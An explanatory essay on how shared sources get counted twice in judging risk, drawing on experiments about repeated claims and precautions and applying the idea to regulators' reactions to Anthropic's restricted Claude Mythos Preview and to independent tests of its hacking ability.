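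Consulting models from different companies may help less than hoped. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones provided more independent evidence, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes.

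The overlap can also grow over time. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from people's opinions and then influences them. If the AI retrains quickly, it learns from opinions it has already shaped, and no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across a range of plausible social networks. If agencies publish risk assessments drafted with such a system, its next version could learn from those assessments and then seem to confirm them.

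Wang also describes an effect in the other direction, which can be large. Rational observers who know that actors may share a source will suspect that they do when they see a long run of identical actions, and will give the run less weight. Suppose the reader of the Heron report starts with a 20 percent chance that each of the five regulators ran its own test. If regulators who test separately each act 60 percent of the time when a claim is true, all five would act in only 8 percent of such cases, and almost never when it is false. Five regulators who respond to the same report might all act every time. When the reader sees that all five acted, her estimate that they tested separately should fall from 20 percent to less than 1 percent. The fall would be smaller if the tests were nearly infallible, but a common source would still explain the unanimity better.

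### Working with guesses

Nobody knows that the ratio for a company report is exactly 4, but a reader can make a usable guess by asking two questions about an action. In how many of 100 cases like this would the agency have acted if the claim were true, and in how many if it were false? People tend to skip the second question, but a reader who can't answer it doesn't yet know whether the action is evidence.

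She can then use a range for each input instead of a single figure. For Heron, she might put her starting probability between 5 and 20 percent, and the ratios for the developer's report and the agency's test between 2 and 6 each. The lowest inputs give a final probability of 17 percent, and the highest give 90 percent. Even a range this wide may be enough for a decision. An official with a threshold of 2 percent should act anywhere in it, while one with a threshold of 50 percent needs to know more. The true answer is less likely to lie near the ends, since every guess would have to be off in the same direction, though that can happen when one nervous or complacent person makes all of them.

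The range also shows where more research would help most. Uncertainty about the starting probability changes the final odds by a factor of nearly 5, and uncertainty about each ratio changes them by a factor of 3. Whether the five regulators were independent changes them by a factor of 243. An hour spent finding out what the regulators had seen is therefore far more useful than an hour spent arguing about whether the report deserves a 4 or a 5. Even with every input at its highest, the reader's estimate stays far below the 99 percent she reached by counting one report six times.

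### The charge of false precision

Some critics think that calculations like these do more harm than good. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a probability needs either a set of similar past events or a trusted theory behind it, and that without either it is just a feeling expressed as a number. The essay criticizes forecasts of human extinction from AI. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the upper estimates of AI experts and the lower estimates of experienced forecasters differed by at least a factor of 100. Track records can't settle who is right, because someone who systematically overstates very rare risks would score almost as well on ordinary questions as someone who doesn't. Averaging the forecasts may not help either, since the forecasters may share biases.

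Much of this criticism is right, and the last point is another form of the correlated-sources problem. The criticism applies most strongly to the starting probability and to any final figure presented as a finding. If a newspaper reported that Heron had "a 64 percent chance" of being able to break into defended networks, readers wouldn't see the half a dozen guesses behind the number, and others might start citing it as an estimate in its own right, which would create a new evidence loop.

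The objection is weaker against a comparison of two calculations that use the same inputs. Treating the five regulators as independent multiplies the odds by 243 whatever the reader believed at the start, and she can see the mistake without trusting the 10 percent. Claims about capability are also easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because someone can test a model again next month. A columnist who writes that five governments can't all be wrong does no calculation but still assumes that they had separate evidence, and readers can't dispute that assumption until someone states it.

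A different remedy is to report ignorance separately. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the claim. These answers give two more figures, Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for the claim, and Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Her Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, since she has seen only one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, since the three unseen sides could also have stars. The gap between the two figures is her ignorance, which a single estimate of 1/3 would not show.

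This method needs the same care about shared sources. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts assign a catastrophe a Belief of 4.5 and 6 percent and admit to a great deal of ignorance. A standard rule for combining independent experts gives 7.8 percent, higher than either. But if both formed their views by reading the same articles, the second expert adds no new evidence, so Lohn uses a method closer to averaging, which gives 5.2 percent. Lohn concedes that different combining rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts are still trying to quantify the unknowable. For the five regulators, Belief and Plausibility would at least let the reader record how little she knows about what they had seen, but she would still have to ask them what it was.

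## What experiments show about repeated claims and precautions

The reader who counted one report six times is invented, and real people may be more careful. Psychologists and economists have tested this, mostly with claims about economies, crops and mobile phones. People tend to overcount a shared source, but how much depends on the kind of claim and how often people hear it. News of a precaution made people slightly more worried in some experiments and no more worried in others.

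### Four articles, one expert

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 Americans read news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve, then rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that it would. A third of them read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. Another third read the same five articles, except that the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. The rest read one article on each side.

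Compared with one article on each side, citing four separate experts raised the average rating by 15 points, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The difference could easily be due to chance. Overlooking the repeated name doesn't explain the result, because most participants were good at picking the right experts from a list afterwards, and the pattern held among those who made no mistakes.

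One sensible explanation is that journalists choose whom to quote, so an expert picked by four of them may be unusually good. To weaken that explanation, Yousif and colleagues ran a second experiment with student essays about a proposed Swedish tax. The students lacked the expertise to check anything, and every favourable essay contained the same six facts, so four essays held no more information than one. Separate sources raised the ratings by 12 points and a single source by 11. Participants could still have assumed that the students all picked the same source because it was the most persuasive.

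In a third experiment, participants had to identify the sources before giving their rating. This made little difference, with increases of 14 and 11 points. But when the researchers dropped the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings in each group, the single source counted for somewhat less than separate ones, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result.

In their fourth experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people whether they would find articles more believable if they had separate sources or shared one. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference and 16 percent chose the shared source. Among those who chose separate sources, articles with separate sources then raised ratings by 20 points and articles with a shared source raised them by 14. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily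 have missed a modest tendency to discount the shared source.

The fifth experiment, in which the articles reported that students had seen a bear on a school campus, had the opposite result. Several witnesses raised the ratings by 23 points, while several articles relying on one witness raised them by only 4, which was not clearly different from zero. People apparently do discount copies when they can picture how the original witness knew. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that nobody can check just by looking.

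Claims about AI can be of either kind. "Heron took control of a simulated network in March" describes an event that someone watched, as the claim about the bear does. "AI will soon overwhelm network defenders" is closer to a forecast about Japan's economy. If the suggestion holds, people are likely to overcount shared sources more for the second claim. The suggestion is uncertain, though, because the bear and economy examples also differ in many other ways.

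### What later studies changed

The original experiments stopped at four repetitions, but people often see a claim more times than that. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed 132 people invented social media posts about genetically modified crops. Everyone began with one post for the crops and one against. They then read nine more posts in favour, three at a time, and rated their agreement after each set. For half the participants, the favourable posts all cited the same expert, and for the others, each post cited a new one.

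After the first three extra posts, confidence rose about equally in both groups. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who saw the same one again. A second experiment with 146 people, in which the experts opposed the crops, gave a similar result with stronger statistical support. So repetition can raise confidence only so far, at least within one sitting, but participants who kept hearing from one expert did keep the confidence they had gained from the first few repeats. Connor Desai and colleagues excluded anyone in the single-expert group who remembered more than two expert names, so that group's results describe people who had noticed the repetition.

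Other studies that Connor Desai and colleagues review found small preferences for independent sources. In one, only 23 percent of participants consistently gave them more weight. In another, people did so only when the researchers strongly emphasised that the sources were independent. Participants' written explanations suggest why the preferences were small. Many took the frequent mention of one expert as a sign that she was especially credible, an inference Yousif and colleagues had tried to rule out.

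A related error, which economists call correlation neglect, is to treat overlapping signals as if they were separate. Suppose one analyst expects a company to sell 100 machines and another expects 40. One newspaper prints the first forecast, and a second newspaper prints the average of the two, 70. A reader who averages the newspapers gets 85 instead of the correct 70, because she has given the first analyst more weight without noticing.

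Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people treat overlapping information as independent, which makes their beliefs swing too far. Individuals differed widely, and some avoided the error. Most participants could do the arithmetic, but they went wrong because they set the problem up badly once it became moderately complex. Drawing their attention to the overlap and to the underlying independent signals changed their beliefs a great deal.

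This is more encouraging than the third experiment by Yousif and colleagues, in which recalling the sources barely helped, possibly because a reader can recall an expert's name without asking whether her fourth appearance adds anything. Neither set of experiments used official actions. Readers may find the overlap harder to spot in restrictions on an AI model than in newspaper articles, because a restriction looks less like a copied quotation, but this is a guess.

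### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested whether people follow earlier decisions against their own evidence, as the cascade model predicts. The experimenters drew coloured balls from one of two urns without revealing which. Each participant privately saw one draw, heard all earlier guesses, and then announced their own guess about the urn. A correct guess earned money. When the first guesses agreed, the best strategy for later participants was to repeat them, whatever their own draw showed.

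Cascades formed in most rounds where following others was the rational choice. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott replicated the result, also paying participants for their own correct guesses.

But forming a cascade doesn't prove that people reason as the model assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices much better than rational updating did. This can be reconciled with the evidence that cascades form, because early guesses are usually right and a later participant's own signal often agrees with them. Only rounds in which her signal conflicts with the earlier guesses can show which one she followed.

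Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated and extended the experiment with 227 people and concluded that fewer than 10 percent could make the deductions that the theory requires. When later researchers made the task harder than Anderson and Holt's, participants also tended to give their own information too much weight and broke cascades that a perfectly rational person would have joined. How often this happens depends on the task, so no single rate from these urn experiments can be applied to regulators.

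An observer can learn much more from agencies' actions if agencies even occasionally follow their own tests against the crowd. In the earlier example of ten agencies with tests that were right 80 percent of the time, the odds stopped at 6 to 1 after the second action. Now suppose that an agency whose test contradicts the crowd trusts its test half the time. From the third agency on, each acts with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, so each action multiplies the odds by 1.5. If all ten act, the odds are about 154 to 1. If agencies trust a contrary test only one time in five, the odds are about 17 to 1. Both are far below the million to 1 that an observer would get by treating every action as a separate test.

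The urn experiments probably give too favourable a picture of regulators in one respect. Each participant had her own draw from the urn, whereas regulators may all have read only the same company report. An official who stubbornly trusts her own judgement adds little information if that judgement comes from the report.

### Precautions read as warnings

The closest research on how people interpret policy responses concerns mobile phones. Scientists have established no health risk from the radio waves that phones and their masts emit within legal limits, but many authorities have taken or recommended precautions because they can't rule one out. Policymakers hoped these precautions would reassure people, but they could also make people think there was something to fear.

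Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested both possibilities on 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck. Everyone read that "electrosmog", a popular name for these radio waves, was being debated and that an international commission considered existing limits adequate. Three groups also read about a precaution. The first read that the commission still recommended keeping exposure as low as possible, the second that many communities wanted masts kept away from places such as schools, and the third that Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter where people spend long periods.

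All three groups rated their sense of threat higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people who had read about no precaution. The difference was statistically significant for the masts and the Swiss limits, and just short of significant for the commission's advice. Some participants also read that scientists were substantially uncertain whether current protection was enough, which had no detectable effect. That is surprising, because such uncertainty is the reason for taking a precaution. People may respond more to what authorities do than to why they do it, or the sentence about uncertainty may have been too mild.

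A second experiment, with 84 people, tested a softer precaution, in which local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. Feelings of threat did not rise significantly, but trust in public health protection fell. Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006), in *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, then studied 639 people at two Swiss universities. They again found that precautions could raise concern and did not increase trust.

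The effect was smaller in broader studies. Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013) ran a version of the experiment in nine countries for *When precaution creates misunderstandings*. They found only partial support, with weaker effects that were less often significant, and no sign that precautions calmed people. Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2019) combined the available studies in *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*. They estimated that information about precautions raised concern by 0.16 standard deviations for phones and 0.17 for masts. At that size, the average person who reads about a precaution is more worried than about 56 percent of those who don't, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. For radio waves in general, the combined studies showed no significant increase.

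Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, had already failed to replicate the effect in 1,717 adults who roughly matched the Australian population, the kind of sample the early work lacked. Advice on reducing exposure, such as using a headset, didn't make the participants significantly more worried than a text stating that the limits were safe.

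Two experiments on 5G networks also found little effect. In *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects*, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025) gave similar advice to some of 727 Germans and 721 Greeks. Only one measure of perceived risk rose, and only in Germany. In *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) tested 2,169 people in the same two countries and found that advice had no clear effect on worry or on trust in the authorities. People did rate phones as more dangerous when asked to imagine taking no precautions (4.26 versus 3.90 on a seven-point scale). This is partly a logical inference, since someone who learns that a headset reduces exposure has a reason to see going without one as riskier.

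These later experiments changed the type of precaution as well as the sample. Early studies often described what authorities had done or wanted to do, while the later ones mostly gave advice to phone users. Practical advice may leave people feeling more in control, and participants in the 2026 experiment did feel better able to reduce their exposure after reading it. Nobody has compared the two types directly. Most policy responses to AI are actions by institutions, so the early studies are the closer comparison, but their samples are weaker, mainly students and university staff.

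### Explaining a precaution doesn't calm people

Boehmert and colleagues told some of their Australian participants that officials were giving the advice for anyone who wished to lower their exposure, not because science had shown it would reduce a risk. This explanation did not lower perceived risk, though it ought to have if people were misreading the precaution as proof of danger. Explaining how well the precautions worked made people more worried about phoning without them.

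In the 2026 experiment, a third of the participants read an explanation that prevention deals with known risks, while precaution applies when a risk is still unproven. Average worry was 3.31 among those who read only the basic facts, 3.44 among those who also read the advice, and 3.61 among those who read the facts, the advice and the explanation. The increase from 3.44 to 3.61 was not statistically significant, but the total increase from 3.31 to 3.61 was.

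Longer texts may be part of the reason. The explanation of effectiveness in the Australian study was by far the longest passage, and in the 2026 experiment average completion times rose from about 6.5 minutes to 9 as the texts grew. People may conclude that an agency wouldn't write so much about something trivial. To separate the effect of the content from the effect of length, researchers would have to give another group an equally long text about something else.

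The differences between countries were much larger than any effect of the texts. Greek participants averaged 4.30 on the worry scale and German participants 2.55. Greece also has stricter exposure limits than international guidelines recommend. The strict limits may have alarmed the public, they may have been a response to public alarm, or both. A survey at one point in time doesn't show which explanation is right, so the experiments are valuable even when their effects are small.

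### Experiments on AI

It is hard to find published experiments on how official warnings, regulations or restricted releases change people's beliefs about AI. The nearest studies address different questions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examines how perceived risk and trust relate to support for regulation, not how regulation affects beliefs about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, so it measures the effect of arguments and discussion rather than of government or company action. A trial registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* has a planned sample of 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group, but the public entry doesn't describe what each group will see.

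Applying the phone results to AI is an inference. It seems reasonable to expect that a precaution against AI would sometimes raise concern and seldom lower it, but the size of the effect is unknown. Phones were familiar, and researchers had studied their health effects for years, whereas a new AI model may be only weeks old and closed to outsiders. Officials are also more likely to know something about the model that the public doesn't, which would justify a stronger public reaction to a precaution. The participants were mostly students or ordinary members of the public, and the journalists, advisers and officials who pass on claims about AI may do better or worse than they did.

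### When it is right to be moved

A rise in concern isn't necessarily a mistake, because the authorities may have private information. Boehmert and colleagues quote a focus-group participant who said, "I'm sure they know more than they're letting on." That suspicion was probably wrong about phones, but it would have been right about the American officials who warned of weaknesses in encryption in December 2026.

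The phone experiments can't show double counting, because the participants in Innsbruck hadn't first read the research that led Switzerland to tighten its limits, so they hadn't already counted that evidence once. The Swiss decision itself was probably news to many of them. The experiments show that actions can change beliefs, which an evidence loop requires, but they don't show that the change was unreasonable. There is no correct score for feeling threatened, and an increase of 0.16 standard deviations may be about right for people who see a precaution as weak evidence of danger.

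People also seem to make the opposite mistake of giving others' opinions too little weight in real controversies where millions disagree, such as climate change. An experimenter who looks only for overcounting would miss this.

To distinguish double counting from sensible learning, researchers need a task where they know how much each item should count. *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (2022) describes such a task, based on a photograph of a dress that some people see as black and blue and others as white and gold. Participants read messages about the dress's colour, some of them up to six times, and then estimated how many people held each view. A person keeps seeing the same colours in the photograph, so a repeated message can't mean that its sender has learned something new. Even so, repetition gave one side more influence on participants' estimates.

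Urn experiments also have a correct answer, because the experimenter knows how reliable each draw is. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, went further by asking for participants' beliefs as well as their choices. An experimenter who sees only choices can't tell whether someone followed the crowd because no draw could change her mind or because her own draw was weak.

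An experiment on AI could combine these ideas by giving participants the earlier figures for Heron, a 10 percent starting probability and a likelihood ratio of 4 for the developer's report. In some groups, a law automatically restricts any model with such a report, so the restriction can't reflect anyone's opinion of the report's quality. In another group, an agency restricts Heron only after a successful test of its own, which also has a likelihood ratio of 4 and whose errors are unrelated to the developer's.

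| What participants learn | Correct answer | Answer if they count every item as new |
|---|---|---|
| The report | 31% | 31% |
| The automatic restriction, without the report | 31% | 31% |
| The report and the automatic restriction | 31% | 64% |
| The report and the restriction after a separate test | 64% | 64% |

In the second row, participants are right to treat the restriction as evidence, because they can infer from it that an alarming report exists. In the third row, anyone who answers 64 percent would be counting the same report twice. In the last row, a participant who still answers 31 percent would be making the opposite error, ignoring a real test.

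## Capability claims: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

The invented model Heron has a real counterpart in Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and declined to sell to the public because of its hacking ability. Within two weeks, financial authorities in the United States, Canada, Britain, the euro area and Australia had held meetings, issued warnings or told the press that they were watching. Some commentators took these reactions as proof that Anthropic was right. There is enough public information to work out roughly what most of the authorities had seen when they acted, and to compare their reactions with tests of the model.

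### What Anthropic claimed

Most of what followed traces back to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which launched a programme of the same name. The company wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. It also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

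Anthropic made two claims about Mythos, one about finding software flaws and one about exploiting them. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in a program, while exploiting it means working out how to use the mistake, for instance to take control of the machine. An attacker needs both skills, and a model can improve greatly at one without improving much at the other. Many people also heard a broader claim that Anthropic hadn't made, that Mythos could get into practically anything. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Wiblin regretted describing it in April as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth".

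Outsiders could check little of this at first. Anthropic gave three examples, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It said the software's maintainers had already repaired all three, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. But the law firm memo *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026) reports that developers had repaired less than 1 percent of the total by mid-April. Describing the other flaws would have helped attackers.

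For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description of the flaw. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it is practically impossible to produce the same code from a different text. When the company releases a description, anyone can check that it had already written it in April. Wiblin takes this as a sign of confidence, since Anthropic will lose credibility if it can't back the claims up. That seems right, though no one can tell from a hash how serious a flaw is until the description appears.

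### What each authority had seen

The first official reaction came on the day of the announcement, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had briefed senior US officials before the release (*Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, Claims Journal, 2026). The officials had therefore heard the company's account, perhaps in more detail than the public had. Nobody has said publicly whether the Treasury or the Federal Reserve had tried the model before the meeting.

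A week later, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic "may have found" a way to break cybersecurity wide open, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He recalled waking up to the news on, he thought, the previous Friday, by which time the press had also reported the American meeting. The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic’s Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026) soon dropped the "may have found" and reported that he had warned Mythos "could" crack the cyber risk world open, which turns a doubt about what Anthropic had found into a statement about what the model can do.

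Most regulators in continental Europe had not been able to test the model, and some said they had been left in the dark, The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reported in mid-April. Some US authorities apparently had access, according to the same article, which was written by the Financial Times. A banking executive told the FT, "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious." Bailey later asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, the global body of regulators he chairs, and the company agreed, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

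| Date in 2026 | Policy response | What its authors had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve meet bank chiefs | Briefings from Anthropic; unknown whether they had a test of their own |
| 10 April | Canada's finance ministry and central bank meet bank executives | No test reported |
| 14 April | Governor of the Bank of England warns regulators | News of Anthropic's announcement |
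| 15 April | A source says the European Central Bank will question banks | No test reported |
| 20 April | Australia's markets regulator says it is monitoring Mythos | Contact with other regulators, agencies and firms |
| 22 April | A Bank of England industry group says the sector is "prepared" | A meeting of its members |
| 15 May | UK authorities issue a joint warning | Probably a UK government body's tests |

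The warning in the last row probably had better grounds than the April reactions. On 15 May the FCA, which regulates British financial firms, joined the Bank of England and the Treasury in warning that current AI models already exceed a skilled practitioner's hacking ability. They named no test and said they were reinforcing existing messages, but the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had published its own test results a month earlier and met the Bank's industry group in May. The warning isn't further evidence of capability for a reader who has already counted AISI's tests.

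Few of these authorities could check Anthropic's account. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reported that only 24 percent of 130 central banks and financial authorities surveyed even collected data on how the industry uses AI. Most of the April rows resemble the case of the five regulators who had all read the Heron report.

### What the bank meeting can prove

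The finance commentator Skinner, in *Is everyone scared of the AI threat?*, wrote of the American meeting: "The reason wasn’t hype – it was capability." He dates the meeting to the Thursday when Bloomberg and Reuters reported it, but it took place on a Tuesday, so he was probably working from press reports. He also writes that Bessent and Powell called the banks in because Anthropic restricted access and involved governments, which undermines his inference about capability.

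This inference holds only if the officials knew something the public didn't and would have acted differently had the claim been exaggerated. They may well have known more, since Anthropic had briefed them. It is harder to believe that they would have done nothing if they had thought the claim exaggerated. Most of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings, so calling them together took little effort, while failing to warn them before a major attack would have been a disaster. The stated aim was to alert banks to possible future risks from Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Officials could reasonably have wanted that even if Mythos was no better than its rivals.

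Suppose the officials would have called the meeting in 95 of 100 cases where such a claim is accurate and in 80 of 100 where the company has overstated it. These numbers are guesses, but they give a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would raise someone's confidence in the claim from 50 percent to 54 percent. The ratio would be 4 only if the officials would have called no meeting in about three out of four cases of overstatement.

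A written account of what the officials had examined could have changed this calculation. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that the meeting produced no rules, record or public statement, and proposes that agencies give attendees a confidential summary. Such a summary would help outsiders only if someone later published the part about evidence.

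Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers wrote in a memo that the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's discussions with the government. In the same memo, they listed the meeting's urgency, alongside the danger Anthropic had described, as a reason for companies to pay more attention to security. This is sensible legal advice, because a bank that ignores a personal warning from the Treasury Secretary may struggle to defend itself after a breach, whatever Mythos can do. But treating the two reasons as separate evidence about the model would count Anthropic's account twice.

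Wiblin makes a more careful version of Skinner's argument. He observes that governments, banks and software firms with more information than the public seem to be acting as if the claims are true, but adds that confidentiality agreements or a wish to stay on good terms with Anthropic might explain their behavior. He leaves the question open. His argument is stronger for the firms than for the financial authorities, because some firms were running the model on their own systems. JPMorgan Chase's head, Jamie Dimon, said in April that it "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". JPMorgan was an Anthropic partner, but it was able to check the model's results itself.

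### The UK institute's tests

AISI, which tests advanced models for the British government, had direct access to Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which it published on 13 April, reports two kinds of test. One consists of short puzzles in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles; before April 2025, no model could solve any at that level.

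The other kind is a simulated network on which a model must carry out a complete attack. AISI's "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer sections, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

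AISI was clear about the test's limits. Its staff had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, much of the usual security software was missing, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

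These results provide far more evidence about Mythos's capabilities than any of the April meetings. AISI depended on Anthropic for access but designed the tests itself, so a mistake in Anthropic's own testing wouldn't affect the results. Mythos could also easily have failed, since no earlier model had managed to finish the same network. However, AISI did not test whether Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in major software, so its results are not evidence for or against that part of Anthropic's claim.

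In May AISI updated its figures in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a few weeks after Mythos, completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between 6 and 3 could be due to chance. The short puzzles had also become too easy to separate the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time, even with little computing power, so AISI could no longer tell how much harder a puzzle the model could solve.

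Other institutions then drew on these tests. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), uses AISI figures of 68.6 percent for Mythos and 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 on expert puzzles. The Mythos figure is a little below the 73 percent AISI first published, but either way the two models are close. The bulletin rightly takes its evidence of ability from the tests and mentions central banks' questions to lenders only as a sign of concern. In a July letter to a parliamentary committee, Bailey (2026) cited AISI on GPT-5.5 and warned that success in simulations doesn't show that a model could reliably attack well-defended targets. He also cited 23,019 "candidate" flaws in open-source software, attributing the number to Anthropic. The test results in the bulletin, the letter and AISI's own posts all come from AISI.

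### Seven months ahead at exploiting flaws

The broadest assessment is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen existing benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, into one index and compared the scores with the trend since early 2025. It ran no tests of its own. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, meaning that on the old trend a model this good would have arrived about 7 months later. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

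Anthropic let testers use an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and gave a stronger version to the Glasswing partners in April. This helps explain why some critics thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Models also already scored so near the maximum on several older benchmarks that a better model could hardly score higher. Both versions were called "Mythos Preview", so people who disagreed about it were sometimes describing different models.

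Epoch AI's finding overlaps with the evidence already counted, because AISI's puzzles and networks are among its inputs. Other inputs came from Anthropic or companies working with it:

- Anthropic built SCONE-Bench, a set of financial programs to attack. Epoch AI entered a score of 100 percent for Mythos Preview on the strength of a remark that the model had exploited every flaw tested.
- The firm Irregular developed CyScenarioBench, but the score for Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's launch post for a later model.
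- The security company XBOW, which had access to Mythos, reported scores on a private benchmark, and Epoch AI couldn't confirm any further details.

Epoch AI attributes much of the jump to four benchmarks. It describes only one of them, SCONE-Bench, as Anthropic's creation, and another is AISI's networks. The result probably doesn't depend on Anthropic's own numbers, though recalculating the index without them would be useful. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploits that let an attacker run any code on a machine. Epoch AI left those results out of the index and cites them only as supporting evidence.

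### An unclear gain in finding flaws

Epoch AI was much less sure about discovery. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded high and critical flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic and a similar programme at OpenAI. If a company raised its monthly spending on searches from $10,000 to $100,000 and found 36 flaws instead of 10, its count would rise by 260 percent even though it found fewer flaws per dollar.

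The figures for Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, have a similar problem. According to Wiblin, its developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025, about 65 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The first increase came before Mythos, when Mozilla was using Claude Opus 4.6 with new software to direct the search. Wiblin's conclusion that both the new software and Mythos made a large difference is plausible, but he was estimating by eye.

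Partners' reports were mostly favourable. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, and Amazon's cloud business found it better than earlier models. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Their reports are first-hand, but Epoch AI warns against treating them as neutral, since Anthropic had given the partners free credits. The total also doesn't show how many flaws an older model would have found in the same code for the same money.

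Anthropic's own benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison. Models must find and exploit software flaws, and a crash is the minimum success. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5 percent. The improvement is real but not enormous, and the benchmark rewards skill at exploiting flaws as well as finding them. The startup Aisle, which sells a competing tool, has claimed that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that those models could have done the same work.

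The most awkward result for Anthropic concerned curl, a data-transfer tool used in more than 30 billion devices. Its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found whatever Mythos could have found. It also reports that the maintainers thought there were few false alarms, even though four of the five reports were false. Other tools may produce far more.

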